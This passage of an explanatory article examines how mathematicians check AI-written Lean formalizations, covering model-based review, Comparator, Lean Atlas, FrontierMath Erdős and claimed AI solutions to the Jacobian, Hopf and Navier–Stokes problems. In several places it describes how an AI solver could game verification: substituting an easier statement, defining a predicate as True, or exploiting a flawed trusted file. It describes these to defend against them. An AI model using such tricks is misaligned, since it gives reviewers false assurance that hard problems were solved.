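The models are less reliable on harder mathematics. Che and colleagues used a different model, Qwen3.5-122B, and measured an accuracy of about 85 per cent overall. But it flagged 78 of 143 graduate-level statements as unfaithful, and only 40 of those flags were correct.

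The usefulness of a flag also depends on how many statements are flawed. Suppose a model misses a tenth of the flawed statements and wrongly flags a tenth of the sound ones. If 140 of 1,000 statements are flawed, the rate that the audit of Formal Conjectures found, the model flags 126 flawed statements and 86 sound ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 are flawed, the same model flags 9 flawed statements and 99 sound ones, so more than nine in ten of its flags waste a reviewer's time.

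Zhang and colleagues saw something similar when GPT-5.2 graded two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of the newer models' translations that compiled. A review by other AI models found real translation errors in only four, though those reviewers had missed about one error in six when tested against human labels. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, so it judged some of its own work. But in nine cases where GPT-5.2 had graded two translations differently, Lean proved them equivalent, a result that doesn't depend on any model's opinion.

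Models catch errors that people miss, as they did in the *Annals* collection. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a model review also found two errors that most of the reviewers had let through. One was a missing hypothesis, a ≤ b, without which the theorem was false.

Source errors escape this comparison, and asking several models doesn't give fully independent opinions, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

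### Writing the final statement by hand

A person can also write the statement and leave only the proof to the AI. Alexeev did this for Problem 367, which is about the part of a number left after dividing out every prime that appears exactly once in its factorization. For 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, that part is 72. Erdős asked, among other things, whether the product of these parts for a fixed number of consecutive integers, starting at n, is always at most some constant times n².

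Van Doorn proposed a disproof that relied on an unproved identity. Tao gave the identity to Google's Gemini Deep Think, which proved it in about ten minutes. Tao then spent half an hour rewriting the proof in more elementary terms, and Alexeev had Aristotle formalize the argument, which took two to three hours. In *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*, dwohnitmok quotes Tao's account that Alexeev wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits".

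This precaution lets a person ignore most of the AI's Lean code. An AI-written lemma in the middle of the proof may be badly stated, but the kernel rejects the proof if the lemma is too weak to support the final theorem. Only the final statement and the definitions it uses have to be right, and Comparator can't check whether they are. Tao doesn't mention any attempted exploit, so Problem 367 is more an example of preventing exploits than of catching one.

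Human-written formal statements also contain many errors. Annotators for *ReForm* found semantic errors in 16.4 per cent of those in miniF2F and 38.5 per cent of those in ProofNet. Writing the statement yourself prevents an AI system from substituting an easier problem, but you can still do so by accident.

### Showing reviewers only what affects the meaning

A large Lean project may have thousands of definitions and lemmas, and a reviewer needs to know which of them can change what the main theorem means. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) presents a tool that finds them. It starts from the theorem and follows every definition in its statement, then every definition those definitions use, and so on. It ignores anything that appears only in a theorem's proof, because Lean's kernel checks proofs.

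In a project on Brownian motion, this cut the list for one theorem from 227 items to 14. For Carleson's theorem on Fourier series, it cut the list from 1,963 items to 5. The reduction is much smaller when a project consists mainly of definitions, averaging 27 per cent in a cryptography project.

Lean Atlas doesn't check whether the remaining items are right, and it leaves out Mathlib, which it treats as trusted. That is reasonable for errors *in* Mathlib, but many misformalizations come from using a sound Mathlib definition wrongly. The error in Problem 274 arose because `Partition` means something unexpected for subgroups. A reviewer using the tool would see the theorem but get no prompt to look up that definition. Yanahama and Sannai measured how much the lists shrank but, as they acknowledge, not how much time this saves. They also don't report any errors that reviewers caught with the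 tool.

### Can people keep up?

Each method takes a different amount of work from people:

| Method | What a person does | What the person must know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading after a claim | Compares the Lean, the site and the original papers | Lean, the field and its literature |
| Proof and disproof attempts | Inspects each success | Enough of the field to tell a slip from a discovery |
| Tests and known cases | Writes a few facts for each definition and proves them | Basic Lean for simple tests, much more for known theorems |
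| Comparison by models | Settles each flag | Lean and the field |
| Handwritten statement | Writes the theorem and its definitions | Lean and the field |
| Lean Atlas | Reads the listed items | Lean, Mathlib and the field |

People who know both Lean and the field are scarce, and AI increases the demand for them. In Firsching's thread, Eric Wieser, one of the repository's main contributors, argued that a mathematician who knows the important questions but not Lean is more useful delegating to AI than not contributing. That is probably true, but that mathematician can't check the result, so a reviewer has to.

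Formal Conjectures gained about 2,700 research statements between May and November 2026, or roughly 15 a day. Its rules require a human who knows both Lean and the subject to review each one. Browning and colleagues took ten months on the 50 *Annals* statements, and their human review still missed errors. At 15 statements a day, reviewers for Formal Conjectures probably can't give each one that much attention. They increasingly use language models to help.

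AI translation also makes more work for reviewers, because a model given Lean's error messages can revise a bad translation until it compiles. When Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 without tools, only 54 of its 227 translations compiled, and their two-model test accepted 45. Lean automatically rejected most of the bad ones. When they gave it Lean's error messages and let it try again, 203 compiled and the test accepted 127. The number that compiled but failed the test rose from 9 to 76. A high number of steps was a useful warning sign. In the runs with error messages, the test accepted 83 per cent of the translations that took one or two steps, but only 12 per cent of those that took 19 to 24.

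Newer models may be making fewer errors per statement, at least on standard textbook material that they could have seen in training, but the volume of statements is still growing. Tao says mathematics is moving from a scarcity of proofs to an abundance, and that its infrastructure and culture aren't ready. He points to First Proof, a 2026 challenge that gave AI systems research problems and produced more potentially viable solutions than experts or automated tools could readily check.

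Human review let through all the flawed statements in the audit, and it doesn't seem to be keeping up on its own. Provers and tests can take over much of the search for statements that are false, vacuous or far too easy. No automatic method yet reliably finds plausible statements that formalize the wrong problem. Language models come closest, but they raise false alarms that take extra work to check.

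Some reviews also have to be repeated, because changing a definition can change the meaning of every theorem that uses it, even if the theorem's text stays the same and all the proofs still pass. Che and colleagues examined 229 pairs of successive versions of Mathlib files, assuming that a person had reviewed all 12,898 theorems in the earlier versions. Using their tool, they found that 118 of these reviews needed repeating. Comparing the text of each theorem before and after would have missed 78 of them.

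## Does fixing the statement before the attempt solve the problem?

Reviewers can also agree on a Lean statement and publish it before anyone attempts a proof, then accept only a proof of exactly that statement. This prevents anyone from adjusting the question to suit an answer, which was a worry with Problem 728.

Lean users were discussing this idea by December 2025. In a thread in the Lean community's archive, Jason Rute wrote that Elliot Glazer wanted a separate file for every open problem in Formal Conjectures and in a similar collection. If someone claimed a solution, anyone could paste it into Lean's online editor and check whether it failed to compile, changed the theorem or assumed extra axioms. Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization now works similarly. People review each problem before it enters the benchmark, and Comparator checks the solutions automatically.

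### What Comparator checks

Comparator works with two files. A trusted file contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof, and the solver's file contains the same theorem with a proof. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation in Lean's package registry, a solution has to meet these conditions:

- The theorem is the same as in the trusted file, and so is every definition that its statement uses.
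- The proof uses only axioms from a permitted list, normally Lean's three standard ones.
- The kernel accepts the whole solution when Comparator runs it through again.

The worthless proof of the Collatz conjecture from earlier defined `ReachesOne n` as `True`, so there was nothing to prove. Comparator rejects the proof if the trusted file has a proper definition and the solver substitutes the empty one, but accepts it if the empty definition is in the trusted file itself.

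The user therefore has to trust that file and everything it imports, including Mathlib. They also have to trust the kernel and the sandbox, an isolated environment that stops the solver's code from interfering with the check. An optional setting adds a second, independently written kernel, so an invalid proof gets through only if both kernels accept it.

Comparator also can't check whether an answer is meaningful. If the question in a trusted file is whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true or false, a solver can fill in the hypothesis itself as the answer. According to Reservoir's page, someone or something else must always check such solutions.

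### FrontierMath Erdős

Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath Erdős applies the method to problems that were unsolved when it was made in August 2026. Bloom chose them from the 652 problems then open on his site, looking for the most difficult and interesting ones. At a minimum, he required that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Adamczewski and Bloom count 68 conjectures from 65 numbered problems.

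If a problem was ambiguous, Bloom picked the version that he thought best captured its spirit, usually the hardest. The benchmark's version of Problem 138 is about the growth of the van der Waerden numbers themselves, so the variant that AlphaProof Nexus proved wouldn't count.

Fifty of the 68 conjectures come from Formal Conjectures. Three of these replace a single entry on the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks how many colours you need to colour the plane so that no two points exactly 1 apart have the same colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, but the original entry left it blank. Epoch wrote one conjecture for each number, so a solver only has to prove or disprove a complete statement.

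An AI pipeline translated the other 18 conjectures into Lean, and Bloom checked each against the original problem. He is unusually well qualified to do this because he knows the site's wording and many of Erdős's papers. Adamczewski and Bloom describe this check only for the 18. For the other 50 they rely mainly on the repository's review, which let through the 14 flawed statements in the audit.

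Each AI model had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time. The models had no internet access but could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch also gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, which don't count towards the score. Across all its attempts, Astra solved five conjectures:

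| Problem | Conjecture, roughly | Result | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Graphs that are almost two-colourable can need infinitely many colours | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | The sums of pairs from a set have many different prime factors | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 1 | A set whose subsets all have different sums must contain a large number | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
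| 548 | A graph with enough edges contains every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Every fraction from 1 up to 2 is the growth rate in some problem about graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The official score counts only Problems 74 and 126. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, against about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

Problem 1 dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of positive whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. One example is {1, 2, 4, 8}, and another is {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In the best sets previously found, it was about 22 per cent of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by proving that the largest member can be less than any given fraction of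 2ⁿ if n is large enough.

Bloom then worked through the argument, found it more natural to describe in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), and posted a detailed sketch on his site. Reading a proof this way also tests the statement. If the disproof had worked only because the statement overlooked the case of zero, he would have noticed as soon as he tried to explain it.

That matters for this benchmark because a model can score by disproving a conjecture. This means a model can still solve a problem when the conjecture is false, but it can also earn a point by disproving a statement that is false only because of a mistake in the Lean code. Two of Astra's five results are disproofs.

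Epoch completed 172 attempts at 56 of the 63 conjectures that Astra never solved, and none succeeded. These failures are some evidence that the unsolved statements have no flaw that makes them easy to solve, but they can't rule out an error that turns one hard problem into another.

Neither the paper nor the benchmark's web page mentions a correction to any of the 68 statements since September, though a small correction might appear only in the code repository. Another Epoch benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, uses purpose-built programs to check answers. Epoch removed two of its problems in July 2026 because their programs couldn't recognize correct solutions reliably enough.

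By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to the page for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. For most outside solutions, the page refers readers to the Erdős Problems site. The page can therefore list a conjecture as solved even if Comparator hasn't checked a proof against Epoch's own statement.

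### The Jacobian conjecture and the Hopf problem

In 2026, people announced AI-assisted solutions to problems much better known than most of Erdős's. For three of them, *Formal Conjectures* reports that the repository already had a Lean statement to test the claim against. The maintainers review every new statement and inspect any proof of an open one by hand. But these general rules don't identify who compared each of the three statements with the original problem.

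The Jacobian conjecture is about maps given by polynomials, such as the one that takes (x, y) to (x + y², y). The inverse of this map, which takes (x, y) to (x − y², y), is also given by polynomials. The conjecture is that a polynomial map always has a polynomial inverse if a certain determinant, calculated from the map's partial derivatives, is a nonzero constant. In this example, the determinant is 1.

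On 19 July, Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample in three variables and said he had found it using Claude Fable 5. A Lean proof in Formal Conjectures confirms it against the repository's existing statement. The example also gives counterexamples in more than three variables, because you can leave the extra ones unchanged. It doesn't settle the conjecture for two variables.

Leaving out one condition could have made the Lean statement easy to refute. The conjecture is about number systems like the complex numbers, where repeatedly adding 1 to itself never gives 0. In arithmetic modulo 2, where 2 equals 0, the map from x to x − x² is a counterexample. Its derivative, 1 − 2x, equals 1, but the map sends both 0 and 1 to 0, so it has no inverse.

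Readers don't have to rely on the Lean statement, though. A counterexample over the complex numbers must send two different points to the same point. Given the polynomials and two such points, anyone with algebra software can calculate the determinant and the map's value at each point, then compare the results with the conjecture in a textbook. This is the easiest of the three claims to check independently.

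The Hopf problem asks whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which is a way of covering it with patches that look like pieces of three-dimensional complex space and fit together by complex-differentiable functions. The ordinary two-dimensional sphere has a complex structure because you can treat it as the complex plane with a point added at infinity. Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has one too, and Alexeev's repository *HopfProblem* contains a Lean proof of the statement in Formal Conjectures.

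Comparing that statement with the original problem requires knowing some topology. Mathematicians have known since the 1940s that the six-dimensional sphere has an *almost* complex structure, which lets you multiply directions by i at each point but doesn't guarantee suitable patches. A definition that left out the patches would have turned the open problem into this old theorem.

Other differences are harmless. A Lean statement might ask only for a complex manifold that you can stretch into the six-dimensional sphere without tearing, and not require their smooth structures to match. The omission makes no difference here because the six-dimensional sphere has only one smooth structure, though in some dimensions spaces with the same overall shape can have different ones.

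*Formal Conjectures* treats both results as confirmed. It cites Alpöge's account of the Hopf problem as a manuscript on his own website, so the Lean proof is stronger public evidence than that manuscript.

### Navier–Stokes and the four official alternatives

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official description, which lists four statements. Proving any one of them solves the problem.

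| Alternative | Space | Outside force | Statement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of three-dimensional space | None | A smooth solution always exists | Open |
| B | A pattern that repeats in every direction | None | A smooth solution always exists | Open |
| C | All of three-dimensional space | Smooth | For some starting flow and force, no smooth solution with bounded energy exists | Proved in Lean |
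| D | A pattern that repeats in every direction | Smooth | For some starting flow and force, no smooth solution exists | Proved in Lean |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, claims to prove C and D. The company gave A and B to some groups of AI agents and C and D to others. One group found a proof after about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.

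In the solution, a fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it. According to the main theorem of *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026), the force acts only in a bounded region and for a limited time, and the fluid's energy stays bounded, but its greatest speed grows without limit as time approaches 1.

Only C allows a force, so C is not the opposite of A. A breakdown without a force would disprove A and also prove C, since a force of zero counts as smooth, but a breakdown with a nonzero force proves only C. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) therefore describes A and B as still open after OpenAI's announcement.

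OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the description of its Lean repository, claims both results for every positive viscosity (the fluid's internal friction). According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI used that repository's statement and changed only the imports, labels, namespace and notation. OpenAI also provides instructions for running Comparator, and if the trusted files come from OpenAI's repository, a successful run shows that the proof matches those files. A person still has to compare the files with Formal Conjectures and with Fefferman's text.

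The condition that most needs checking is that the force is smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already used rougher forces to produce breakdowns in related equations. A Lean statement that allowed a rougher force could have been much easier to prove.

Small changes in notation could also weaken the claim. In Mathlib, `ContDiff ℝ ∞` means "smooth", but replacing `∞` with `⊤` makes it mean "analytic", a stricter condition. It is easier to show that no analytic solution exists than that no smooth one does.

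Specialists have mostly commented publicly on the result rather than the Lean code. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". This is good evidence that a breakdown with a smooth force answers the question he set, but not that he compared the Lean with his text line by line. Córdoba was more cautious in Scientific American, saying, "If it's done, that will be a big surprise for us."

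*Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* says that no refereed independent verification existed as of 12 September. A later paper, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), constructs solutions for the same kind of breakdown and cites OpenAI's 166-page manuscript. *Part II* followed in November 2026.

OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize. Clay's rules would require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to thedreamers.us.

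### The theorem can match when the written proof doesn't

Comparator doesn't compare the Lean proof with the proof in the accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example of how the two can differ. They wrote an argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, deliberately using the wrong factorization, (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, whereas the polynomial equals 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof of the same theorem.

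They found differences in OpenAI's work too. One lemma estimates the solution of an auxiliary equation from the derivatives of the function on the equation's right-hand side. To control m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of that function. The closest Lean theorem uses m + 5, so it is weaker than the lemma. The pressure estimate also differs, in both the bound and the argument for it.

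These differences don't weaken the main theorem. The kernel accepted the whole Lean proof, so the weaker lemma must be strong enough for it. The paper's sharper estimate also appears to be right. Solving the auxiliary equation loses one power of frequency, but with four extra derivatives the terms of the resulting series still shrink like the inverse cube of the frequency, so the series converges in two dimensions.

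Bastounis and colleagues argue that OpenAI's written proof needs the same peer review as any other paper, because the Lean proof doesn't verify the written proof's lemmas. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They are right that the lemmas still need review, and this affects anyone who wants to reuse them or learn from the argument. OpenAI describes its repository as a formalization of the papers' *results*, which is a narrower claim than having checked every step.

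They also argue that resolving ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given computer program will ever stop. No program can solve even that problem in every case. But this result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out specialists being able to compare one page by Fefferman with one theorem in Lean.

### An exact match to a flawed statement

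Problem 124 already had a fixed, public statement, but it contained the "= 1" slip. Comparator would have accepted a proof of that statement, because the theorem and the trusted file would have contained the same mistake. It would also have accepted proofs of the faulty versions of Problems 1054 and 944.

Even a famous problem can be formalized incorrectly. In March 2025, Kim Morrison pointed out in a thread archived by the Lean community that an early Lean version of the Navier–Stokes problem, part of a collection of Millennium Prize problems, had a flawed final statement. The theorem was that, for a given `problem`, either a smooth solution exists or the solution breaks down, but `problem` already included the starting conditions. If "breaks down" means that no smooth solution exists, one of the two must be true for any starting conditions, so the theorem can be proved by logic alone, without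 showing anything about fluids.

Combining Fefferman's own alternatives into one theorem would cause similar trouble. "A or C" is easy to prove, because if A is false, some flow breaks down without a force, which proves C. The prize is for establishing a particular alternative, so the Lean statement has to specify which one. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, apparently a later version of the same collection, lists A, B, C and D separately. It also labels its statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, as incomplete and not a valid target.

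Maintainers who find an error in a fixed statement must either leave it in place or correct it, and correcting it can change the question after a proof has arrived. Formal Conjectures freezes each release and leaves corrections to the next. Each release also specifies a version of Mathlib, because an update to the library can change what a theorem means. A claim to have proved one of these statements should name the release, since the next one may state the same problem differently.

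Many problems have no reviewed Lean statement to start from. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a review before the proof attempt. One AI agent drafts the Lean version of a research paper, and another compares its main theorems with human-supplied statements. The reviewing agent can't edit the draft or see the paper's proof. A third agent repairs any mismatches, and the proving agents start only after the reviewer has approved the statements.

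The system formalized all seven target theorems from two papers on four Erdős problems. Its reviewing agent should catch many translation errors before anyone spends computing time on mistranslated statements. But the agent treats the human-supplied statements as correct, so it would approve an exact translation of a problem that Erdős or Bloom had misstated.
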